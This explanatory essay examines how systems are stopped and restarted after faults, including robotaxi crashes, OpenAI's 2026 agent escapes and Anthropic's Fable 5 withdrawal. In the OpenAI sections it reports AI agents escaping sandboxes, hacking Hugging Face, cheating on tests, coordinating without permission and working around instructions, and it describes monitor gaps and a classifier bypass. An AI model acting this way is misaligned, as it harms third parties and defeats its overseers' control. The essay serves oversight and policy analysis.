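Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the car's data. Their report, published in January 2024, found that one of the car's cameras had the woman's feet and lower legs in view from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. Exponent thought an alert human driver would have known there had been some sort of impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

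Pulling over is usually a good rule, because a car that stops in a traffic lane can cause another crash or hold up an ambulance. San Francisco's fire department had been complaining about stationary robotaxis for months. Under Arizona's rules, which the NTSB quotes, a driverless car that fails must reach "a reasonably safe state, such as bringing the vehicle to a complete stop". Cruise's car was in such a state after its first stop. It then pulled over because its software treated the roadside as safer, which was true only if nobody was under the car.

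Cruise's car chose its safe state using the same perception that had just failed. A collision is evidence that the software may be wrong about its surroundings, since a car that perceives them correctly usually doesn't hit anything. It would be safer for the car to stay put after any contact with a person, or with something it can't identify, until a human has looked through the cameras. This takes time and blocks a lane, but people can clear the lane later, whereas the pull-over began within seconds and didn't need a remote worker's approval.

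Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed their software so that they would stay stationary after this kind of collision. It estimated that, without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fault that rare is very unlikely to appear in ordinary test driving, so developers have to anticipate it, for instance by asking what each safety manoeuvre would do if the car had misclassified the event that triggered it.

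### Uber's return to the road

Uber stopped all its tests on public roads the day after the Tempe crash. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's permission to test there a week later, and the company closed its Tempe operation in May. It resumed testing in Pittsburgh on 20 December 2018, after an internal review and an external one it had commissioned.

Uber's changes addressed most of what had gone wrong. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It no longer waited a second before braking, and it braked hard even if it could only reduce the force of a collision. Uber changed the frequency of its radars so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. It put a second person back in each car and installed a camera that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the driver looked away for several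 seconds. It limited each person to four hours in the driver's seat per shift. It also set up a separate safety department and let any employee ask for testing to stop.

Uber ran its new software through a simulation of the Tempe crash. The software identified the pedestrian 88 metres away and started to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This shows that the repair addressed the fault, but it tests only the case that the engineers were trying to fix. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the one-second delay. That result came from driving at up to 25 mph and might not hold at 45 mph.

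Uber restarted testing cautiously. Its cars drove a one-mile loop near its headquarters at no more than 25 mph, compared with up to 45 mph in its earlier tests in Tempe. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the lower top speed cut the longest braking distance by about two thirds.

Pennsylvania's transport department gave Uber a permit under guidance it had written partly in response to the Tempe crash. Applicants had to describe how they trained operators and dealt with inattention, and the department asked all six applicants for more information before approving them. But companies could legally test without a permit, so the state could do little more than withhold its endorsement. Uber still decided whether to restart, and its restart was more careful than the rules required. Pennsylvania did not ask for a second operator at speeds up to 25 mph, for example.

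Arizona had suspended Uber but had not changed its rules. In November 2019 the NTSB pointed out that any other developer could still test there just as Uber had on the night of the crash. It recommended that Arizona require companies to apply for a permit, with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and have experts review each application before issuing one. Uber sold its self-driving unit to a competitor, Aurora, at the end of 2020.

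### What California asked of Cruise

Cruise could not make the same decision for itself. California requires a permit to test or operate driverless cars, and on 24 October 2023 its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The DMV said that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety.

The second reason concerned a meeting the day after the crash. The DMV said that Cruise had shown it video only up to the car's first stop, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said that it had played the whole video. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise's staff had tried to show all of it but that a bad internet connection had probably interfered. It also concluded that the staff knew about the dragging but did not mention it aloud. It found poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude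 to regulators, but no deliberate plan to deceive. Cruise paid for the investigation, which is a reason to read the finding with some care, although the investigation also criticized the company.

Federal authorities were harsher. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) because its crash reports had left out the dragging. In November, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and agreed to a $500,000 fine.

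The DMV set no end date for the suspension. It gave Cruise the steps for applying for reinstatement and said it would not approve an application until it was satisfied that Cruise had met the requirements. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so it could restart in stages. It had also halted its driverless cars in other states, and in 2024 it resumed driving in Phoenix, Dallas and Houston with people at the wheel. It never got its California driverless permits back. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the time and money needed to expand it and the growing competition.

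The software repair took about a month, but more than a year later Cruise had still not returned to driverless service in California. Much of that delay came from its lack of honesty with regulators. A regulator that depends on a company's own data, as foreign regulators depended on Boeing's, can judge a repair only if it trusts that data. Once Cruise had lost that trust, a sound fix to the pull-over software was not enough to restore its permits. Cruise also had no operator to take the blame, and the penalties fell on the company. Its chief executive resigned within seven weeks of the crash.

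### Rules since Cruise, and a recall without a halt

The DMV can suspend a permit immediately if a company's cars pose an unreasonable risk to the public, and the company has to fix the problem before it gets the permit back. Suspending thousands of cars over a fault that appears only in heavy rain would be excessive, and a regulator with no milder option may do nothing. In 2025 the DMV therefore proposed rules that would let it instead restrict a fleet's size, its speed, the streets it uses or the weather it drives in.

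California's AB 1777, passed in 2024, deals with smaller failures, for which police could not easily ticket a car without a driver. From 1 July 2026, the law allows an officer to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, which must pass it on to the DMV. These notices could reveal a pattern of failures before anyone is hurt. The law also requires companies to keep their cars out of an area when emergency services tell them to, which amounts to an override for a whole fleet.

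In the autumn of 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, found that cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, were illegally passing school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Cameras on the buses had recorded 19 cases by late November. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were traveling to and from school, but Waymo declined. Waymo had already updated its software, and in December it filed a recall with NHTSA that covered 3,067 cars.

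Cars usually don't have to be brought in for a software recall. Waymo sent the update over the air and kept the fleet running throughout, so nobody had to decide whether the evidence was good enough for a restart. The district kept recording violations after the update, and in January 2026 the NTSB opened an investigation. Nobody had been injured in these cases, and stopping the whole service might have put some passengers into cars with worse drivers. But the district wanted only a pause of a few hours a day until the repair was shown to work. Its cameras supplied the best evidence that the repair had not worked, but it had no authority to impose the pause.

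## OpenAI's halted training runs of 2026

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, could pause the systems it was worried about, unlike Austin's school district. But for weeks in the summer of 2026 its staff did not recognise what their evidence meant. In July, AI agents left a test environment designed to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In September another agent got out, this time during training.

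OpenAI halted much of its research on advanced models after each incident. It restarted halted systems four times before mid-October, including two smaller cases, and authorized each restart itself.

### A limited return for a long-running model

The earliest of these halts involved an internal model that was built to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff who tried the model saw behaviour its tests had missed. In one case, they told it to post its results only to the company's internal chat, but the benchmark it was working on called for publication on a public website. Earlier models had given up at that point, whereas this one spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions and published the results on the website.

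OpenAI paused access and turned the failures it had observed into new tests. It trained the model to retain its instructions through long sessions. It also built a monitor that reviews a whole session instead of one action at a time, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to an outcome nobody would approve. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the model may continue but is also the person waiting for the work.

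Before restoring access, OpenAI put the model back into a small set of situations where it had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. One missed action was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, but it timed out. If the timeout contributed to the low rating, the rating was too low, because a similar command might not time out.

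OpenAI then restored access for a limited group and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. It published this account on 20 July, the same day its staff connected another model to the break-in at Hugging Face.

### The restart on 7 July

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test of how well AI models can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and some from a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it sells. The agents were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives these dates:

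| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent exchanging messages with others and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about agents taking the test; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Agent activity crashes an internal service; staff find that agents have taken control of it and switch it off |
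| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 19 July | An alert about agents inside OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in, tells Hugging Face and begins containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part publicly |

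OpenAI's staff had more than six weeks to respond, counting from the observation in May, or two weeks counting from the June alert, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute. The staff had plenty of time and at least two warnings, so their failure was in understanding the fault and deciding to act.

On 27 June the responders correctly traced the alert to the test, then advised against stopping it. The agents were supposed to attack a target inside the test, but they were using the company's own infrastructure. OpenAI does not give the responders' reasons. Perhaps they dismissed the activity because a test of hacking skill is bound to look like hacking.

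A service crash caused the halt on 5 July. OpenAI's security staff withdrew the agents' credentials, closed the weaknesses they had found and rebuilt the service, and the tests were running again within two days. The repairs dealt with the route the agents had taken, but not with their tendency to look for routes or their habit of passing discoveries to one another. The leaders of the response did not know how much the agents had been communicating, although another team had seen some of it in May. The Lion Air captain's incomplete log entry had led to a similarly misdirected repair.

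The research model had also been in training while the unintended channels were open, so its habits may have formed then. One day after the restart, agents using it escaped by a different route. Before the real tests resumed, a trial run with agents trying to escape might well have found that route first.

### A halt that took nine days

Published dates for the incident vary because they refer to different events. Some accounts date it from 8 July, when the agents regained internet access, and others from 11 July, when the break-in began. OpenAI's online timeline lists the rebuilt service under 8 July, but its technical report dates the restart of the tests to 7 July.

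There is also some confusion about who detected what. In its disclosure of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the alert on 19 July, which concerned agents inside OpenAI's network, but Hugging Face had already detected, contained and announced the intrusion into its own systems. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data had been affected. The two companies realised they were investigating the same incident when stolen credentials that OpenAI had found matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced.

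On 20 July OpenAI blocked the test entirely. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI also shut down the service that supplied computing environments for training. By 23 July staff believed they had stopped all work involving the research model's family and locked away its files. On 25 July OpenAI ended all training and use of the model and others derived from it. On 29 July staff found and shut down one more saved version from the same family that was still in light use.

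The first containment measures came within about a day of the alert, but a complete halt took nine days longer. A company that runs many versions of a model for many teams needs an inventory of them to be able to stop them all. OpenAI has since been building tools that let responders find and halt tests across the company by type of test or agent.

### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, announced a new rule for serious alerts. An automated monitor examines agents' actions and, where available, their chain of thought, which is the written reasoning a model produces as it works. Fast detectors run all the time and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light. If the monitor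 finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

On 27 June the run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. The August rule, which had no equivalent at Knight Capital, stops a run unless someone has shown that it is safe to continue. A responder who is still unsure after half an hour therefore no longer has to weigh a suspicion against the cost of an expensive run.

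The rule also helps with a conflict of interest. Much of the harm from a missed breach can fall on somebody else, as it did on Hugging Face, so people who decide case by case will probably pause too rarely, even if they mean well.

The effect of the August rule depends on what counts as a false alert. The June responders could explain where the activity came from, and if "this is only a test run" had been enough to clear an alert, the run would have continued under the August rule too. Under a stricter reading, responders would have to show that the agents had stayed within their permissions.

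False alarms also affect how well the rule works. In an invented example, the monitor sends 100 critical alerts, two of them real, and responders clear 90 of the 98 false ones in time. They pause ten runs, eight of them needlessly, which is worthwhile if missing a breach does more harm than four needless pauses. But people who have cleared 90 alerts in a row may clear the next one too easily. If they wrongly dismiss one of the two real alerts, the rule catches only one breach and still causes eight needless pauses. OpenAI could measure how often this happens by planting realistic test alerts among the others.

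OpenAI estimates that the monitor needs roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it checks, though this varies a good deal between jobs. For a test that occupies 1,000 chips, the monitor would need about 200 more. In August OpenAI required this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing that involved tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Even if everyone meets these targets, an hour can pass between discovering concerning activity and deciding to pause. That would have been soon enough in July, when the agents took three days to get from the internet to Hugging Face's systems, but an agent that performs 20 actions a second takes 72,000 in an hour. The rule also depends on someone answering the page, so OpenAI was working on a way to end tests automatically if responders don't reply promptly. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*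 (2026) gives fully automatic shutdown for severe cases as the eventual goal.

### The replay of July's records

OpenAI was not running these monitors on the July tests. It later applied its monitoring to the records of what the agents had written and done, and concluded that the system in use by late August would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

A day's warning would have been enough to stop the agents. One reason to treat this result with caution is that OpenAI wrote that it used hindsight during its investigation to improve the monitor's ability to detect the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. A monitor tuned on a known failure will naturally do well on that failure. Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash had the same limitation.

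A replay of records also can't show what the agents would have done if somebody had interrupted them. The recorded agents carried on undisturbed, but a live agent may try something else when a safeguard blocks it, as OpenAI's long-running model had done when an automatic check got in its way. The replay doesn't show how people would have responded either. Staff received a genuine alert on 27 June and let the run continue, so an earlier page would have prevented the break-in only if someone had acted on it. Records of one incident also reveal little about how often the monitor would raise false alarms on ordinary work.

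For the long-running model's replay, OpenAI instead ran the model again in reconstructed situations, which allowed it to react to the new safeguards. However, OpenAI notes that the model might not repeat the same unwanted action, because of chance and imperfect reconstruction. If it behaves well on the second run, the replay doesn't show whether the safeguard would have caught that action.

A fresh test would give agents new tasks in an environment with weaknesses that the monitor's designers had not seen. The usual on-call staff would be working without knowing that a test was in progress. The test would measure missed escapes, false alarms and the time until everything had stopped. After the incident, OpenAI ran one new experiment, which measured how often a model attacked systems outside its task. With the instructions and software from OpenAI's products, the rate fell more than a hundredfold.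 This is better evidence than a replay, but it applies less well to tests like the one in July, because OpenAI deliberately omits some protections from those tests.

Old records are still worth searching for incidents missed at the time. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on drug spending gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI discovered this only on 11 August, 54 days later, during a review of its models' past activity. It told the Australian government on 10 September, after another 30 days. The authorities said that the agent had not accessed anyone's personal data.

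### Resuming one workload at a time in August

After the July incident, OpenAI paused research use of its most advanced models wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then examined each kind of training or testing job to decide whether it could resume. OpenAI later acknowledged that the pause "did not halt all research".

OpenAI required stronger isolation from surrounding computers before it resumed any workload that ran code written by a model. It also required the new monitoring and added controls meant to prevent a single compromised service from giving agents internet access on its own. It moved safety and alignment research to the new environments first. The test that had led to the break-in stayed off, and less risky tests of hacking ability did not resume automatically. In July, by contrast, OpenAI had resumed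 such tests as soon as it finished the immediate repairs.

For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on the models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August, while researchers used smaller runs to look for problems and gather evidence that the safeguards worked. Requiring more evidence at each stage of a restart is sensible, but OpenAI published no threshold for the last stage, so outsiders can't tell what result would have kept the largest run on hold.

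OpenAI added to these conditions because of a separate concern about Astra, a model it was preparing for release. On 7 August it said that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra and paused any internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. OpenAI said Astra had not taken part in the Hugging Face break-in. It extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, and on 18 August a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting for environments that met the new standard.

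By then OpenAI could explain the fault much more fully than when it acted in early July. It identified four patterns behind the agents' behaviour: cheating to earn a higher score, refusing to give up on tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. Some agents objected and withdrew. Others had doubts about attacking an outside company but continued, one of them after another agent messaged it to go ahead.

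Stronger containment does not change any of these patterns. OpenAI had found that one training run behind the research model had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating, so part of the cause was what the model had learned. The company therefore began to reward models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, and to train them to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. It did not return the research model to service.

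### The alert on 20 September

An incident on 20 September provided something like the fresh test that the replay could not. An agent in a training environment reached a public chatbot on the internet while trying to identify the author of a blog post. According to Mediafax, which relays OpenAI's incident report, the monitor detected this about 15 minutes later, and a human reviewer began to examine it three minutes after that. But the run stopped only after about two and a half hours.

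If the monitor had rated the alert as critical, the August rule called for a pause by about the 45th minute. The run continued for more than an hour and a half after that. Detection took roughly a tenth of the total time, so a faster alarm would have made little difference.

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports in its headline that the "kill switch failed". Arutz Sheva's *מודל פרץ מגבלות*, which cites Fortune, adds that a mechanism meant to stop the training automatically failed and that engineers had to end the run themselves. This failure does not explain why the run continued for two hours after a person had started to look at the alert. Perhaps the reviewer assumed that the automatic stop had worked, or needed time to find someone who could end the run. OpenAI then revised its operating procedures for such interventions, which suggests that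 people were part of the delay.

When OpenAI looked further, it found more agents that had reached outside services in a similar way, but the monitor had not always rated these cases as severely as OpenAI expected. Some alerts were also misread because an agent that hadn't obtained the information it was looking for seemed to have failed to reach the internet, even though requests had left the environment. As with the long-running model's command that timed out, this confuses what an agent achieved with what it was able to do.

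Reports give different dates for this incident. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, a syndicated report, gives 2 September, while Mediafax and TechSpot, both citing OpenAI's incident report, give 20 September. The later date fits OpenAI's statement that it resumed training on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) also places the escape on the weekend before 26 September. The 20th was a Sunday and the 2nd a Wednesday, so "September 2" is probably "September 20" with a digit missing.

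It is less clear when the wider pause began. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI decided to pause hours after disclosing, on Friday 25 September, that it was reviewing its agents' behavior on federal websites during the summer. TechSpot says that OpenAI's incident report instead links the pause to the escape on the 20th. OpenAI's count of 11 days also starts on the 20th, when it stopped the affected run. The broader halt may have begun that day or in the following days, and the public learned of it on the 25th.

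### Eleven days of repairs

OpenAI said in September that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again. Kahn describes the upgrades made after July as insufficient. OpenAI had designed them so that a single failure would not let an agent out, but an agent got out through a gap in the network restrictions.

The September repairs added two independent blocks, either of which should be enough to prevent the same kind of escape. OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved, and to start a new run with more alignment measures and tests. Starting over discards some expensive work, but it avoids working out what the model had learned from its time outside, which would be difficult for the reasons Orseau and Armstrong gave about records of interrupted training.

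OpenAI then set teams of AI agents to attack its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents found unknown software weaknesses and mistakes in how it had set up its services, some of which let the agents escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI also barred internet access for this training.

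This was much stronger evidence than OpenAI had in early July, because it came from agents that were actively trying to get out. But the search found several serious holes in a few days, which suggests that more may remain. A second search after the repairs would be informative if it found far fewer. OpenAI reported that its testers did not find a route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors. This does not rule out routes that are hard to exploit, and July's agents were remarkably persistent. It also does not rule out routes that the monitors can see. Those are tolerable only if somebody stops the agent in time, and that step failed in September.

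OpenAI gave this account on 23 October, three weeks after the restart, which was too late for anyone outside the company to use it to argue for a longer pause.

### What outsiders checked

Several outside organisations examined OpenAI's work, but none is reported to have held a veto over a restart. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped validate the findings about July. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the risks of advanced AI, investigated how the models had behaved and published their own report. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leaders, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security. After July, OpenAI planned to set clearer rules about who could stop a run and who could approve its restart.

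METR and Redwood also took part in a trial of embedded evaluation, in which outside researchers work within a company with access to its internal systems. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms of the trial, which ran from 21 July to 11 August. Each organisation sent one researcher. The researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but on site they were accompanied by OpenAI employees and had to use OpenAI's devices. They wrote a 61-page report for the company and agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently reveal what it had removed.

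The evaluators found several ways agents might avoid OpenAI's monitoring, including one that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. They also estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the activity of internal agents using stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. The 30-minute rule has no effect on the rest, however quickly people respond to alerts. The figures describe the monitoring system as it was on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding the system during the trial.

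OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed all the flaws affecting the safeguards in its products, but METR and Redwood said in October that they had not verified this. Those flaws are separate from the ones OpenAI repaired in September, and the trial ended almost six weeks before the escape on the 20th. The trial therefore provides no outside confirmation of the repairs on which the October restart relied.

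UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. AI companies worry that such evaluators could carry trade secrets to competitors. That is a reasonable ground for controlling what evaluators take away or publish, but a weaker one for keeping them from testing a repair. Before a restart, an evaluator could attack the repaired environment and report only whether the agents escaped and how long it took to stop them.

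## Laws on stopping and restarting AI, and the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

OpenAI decided when to restart its systems in 2026. Anthropic, a rival AI company, didn't have that choice in June, when the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most capable models and the company then withdrew them for all users. The models were available again in less than three weeks. The government had no law for stopping an AI system, so it used its powers over exports. Members of Congress have since proposed several such laws. The European Union already has such a law, but its main rules on human oversight don't apply yet.

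### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Perez explains that it was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers could use. Fable 5 had classifiers that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, so the public version's safety depended on those classifiers.

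Amazon researchers found a way around them. With their method, Fable 5 would find weaknesses in software and show how to exploit them, according to Anthropic's account in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user. It had 90 minutes to do so, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites.

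The override was quick because people use these models over the internet, so Anthropic could stop serving them. But the order was based on users' nationality, even though the fault was in the classifiers. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, an American who knew the bypass could have kept using it. Because it could not, people who used Fable 5 only to translate letters also lost access.

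Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. If other models could do the same things, withdrawing this one protected very little. The absence of harm is a weaker argument, because if the government has to wait for harm before issuing an order, the order may come too late to be effective. Outsiders can't easily judge whether the bypass was narrow, because the government disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

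Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocked the demonstrated bypass. According to Perez's notes, the New York Times reported on 26 June that the government had loosened its restrictions on Mythos. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned on 1 July.

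This restart had a known cause, a specific repair and an outside body with restart authority, which is more than most of OpenAI's restarts had. Perez describes the return as conditioned on evidence, but that evidence is harder to assess. The government never published the directive or stated its legal basis. It is unclear whether the new classifier had to withstand only the Amazon researchers' method or also variations on it, or how many harmless requests it was allowed to refuse. Checking that the classifier blocks the demonstrated bypass is necessary but, like Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, it tests only a failure the engineers already knew about.

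A week before the directive, the president had signed an executive order on AI stating that it did not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. OpenAI also delayed GPT-5.6 in June, under protest, after a government request that relied on voluntary agreements. So within a month the government held back two companies' models without any general power to do so, and there were no published rules on what either company had to demonstrate to get its model released.

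### Article 14 and the stop button

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and puts most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. These are safety components of regulated products, or systems used in one of eight listed areas, such as education and the administration of justice. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee such a system while it is in use. The provider, usually the company that developed it, must supply it in a form that enables the overseer, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

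1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
2. remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
3. interpret the system's output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

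The fifth item is better than a bare requirement for an off switch because it refers to a safe state, which means the provider has to consider the effects of a halt. However, the article sets no time limit and doesn't require the provider to show that an overseer can act within the response window, so a system could have a working stop button that always takes effect too late.

Perez lists other questions the stop-button requirement leaves unanswered, including who may stop a system, when, and who is accountable if nobody acts in time. Article 26 partly answers the first by requiring the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An employee who has to phone a manager before pressing the button arguably lacks that authority.

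The provision on automation bias is weaker than it looks. A provider could comply by adding a page on the subject to the manual, which would probably reduce errors less than Skitka's training did, and even that training only partly reduced students' errors.

When a system uses biometric data, such as faces, to identify people at a distance, Article 14 generally requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Pairs did no better than individuals in Skitka's experiment, but the two people in each pair sat at the same simulator and had different jobs. Two officers who examine a match without seeing each other's answer are more likely to catch an error. EU or national lawmakers can waive the requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum work where they consider two checks disproportionate.

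These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment adopted that summer postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the eight listed areas and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products.

Many AI agents will fall outside Article 14 even then. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones. An agent that sorts email or writes ordinary code usually would not be high-risk. They also argue that the Act assumes a system with clear boundaries, stable risks and well-defined roles for the people and companies involved, which agents often lack. An agent may combine one company's model with another's software and passwords from a third, and a stop button on the software does not disable passwords the agent has already copied elsewhere.

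Separate rules cover general-purpose models such as Fable 5. Article 93 lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall one. In June 2026, Europeans lost access to Fable 5 because of an American order, and no European authority could have restored it. Each country could decide whether to let the 737 MAX fly again, but a model that runs on its developer's servers can return only when the developer's government allows it.

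### After a fault under the EU Act

The Act has no article on restarts, but several provisions cover parts of the problem. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities. Article 26 requires deployers to suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed creates such a risk.

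Article 73 covers serious incidents, such as a death or lasting damage to property. The provider normally has up to 15 days to report one, ten if someone has died, and two if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. It must then investigate. Before it informs the authorities, it may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule protects evidence that people often destroy with good intentions, for instance by reinstalling the software to see whether the fault goes away. But once the provider has informed the authorities, it doesn't have to wait for their permission, so the evidence may be gone before they respond.

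Article 43 comes closest to requiring revalidation. After a "substantial modification", a high-risk system must undergo a new conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose.

Suppose a hospital's triage software starts ranking stroke patients too low. The hospital suspends it and tells the provider, which finds that a data feed has been sending ages in months instead of years. The provider corrects the feed but does not change the software. It can plausibly argue that this was not a substantial modification, in which case the Act requires no new assessment. The hospital could switch the software back on the next morning because the provider said the problem was solved. The provider's diagnosis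 might be right, but nobody has to check whether the software should have flagged an age of 800, or whether other feeds have similar errors.

The Act requires a new assessment when the system changes, not after an accident alone, and the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 has the same trigger for new tests. For most of the listed uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself. National authorities can order a provider to correct or withdraw a dangerous system and can restrict it if the provider doesn't comply, so in a serious case they may in effect decide whether it restarts. The Act doesn't specify what evidence they should require before lifting a restriction.

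### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) in the US House as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. The draft that Lieu's office published, dated 13 July, covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It would apply to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security would revise these definitions annually through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

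Covered companies would have to be able to stop a system from producing output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down. When writing the detailed rules, CISA would have to consider a graduated framework that also includes slowing a system, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving dependent work to a backup or an earlier version. It would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

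The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Four kinds of event count:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage;
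- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only one of these requires actual damage, so the Secretary could act against a system that had tampered with its monitoring even if no one had been hurt. The order must be proportionate to the incident. The company must preserve the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and records of its operation, which would help anyone who later investigates the fault. CISA must verify that the company has complied.

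| Step | Who takes it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Report a covered incident | Company | 15 days after learning of it |
| Order a halt or a milder measure | Secretary of Homeland Security | None |
| Petition for reconsideration | Company | 48 hours after the order, which stays in force |
| Decide on the petition | Secretary, through CISA | 5 days; no answer counts as a refusal |
| Ask a federal appeals court for review | Company | 60 days after the order |
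| Lift the order after a repair | Not specified | Not specified |

The maximum fine is $20 million a day for defying an order and $2 million a day for other violations. For a company that only just meets the revenue test, 25 days at the higher rate would equal a year's revenue from the system, so few companies would try to protect their revenue by defying an order.

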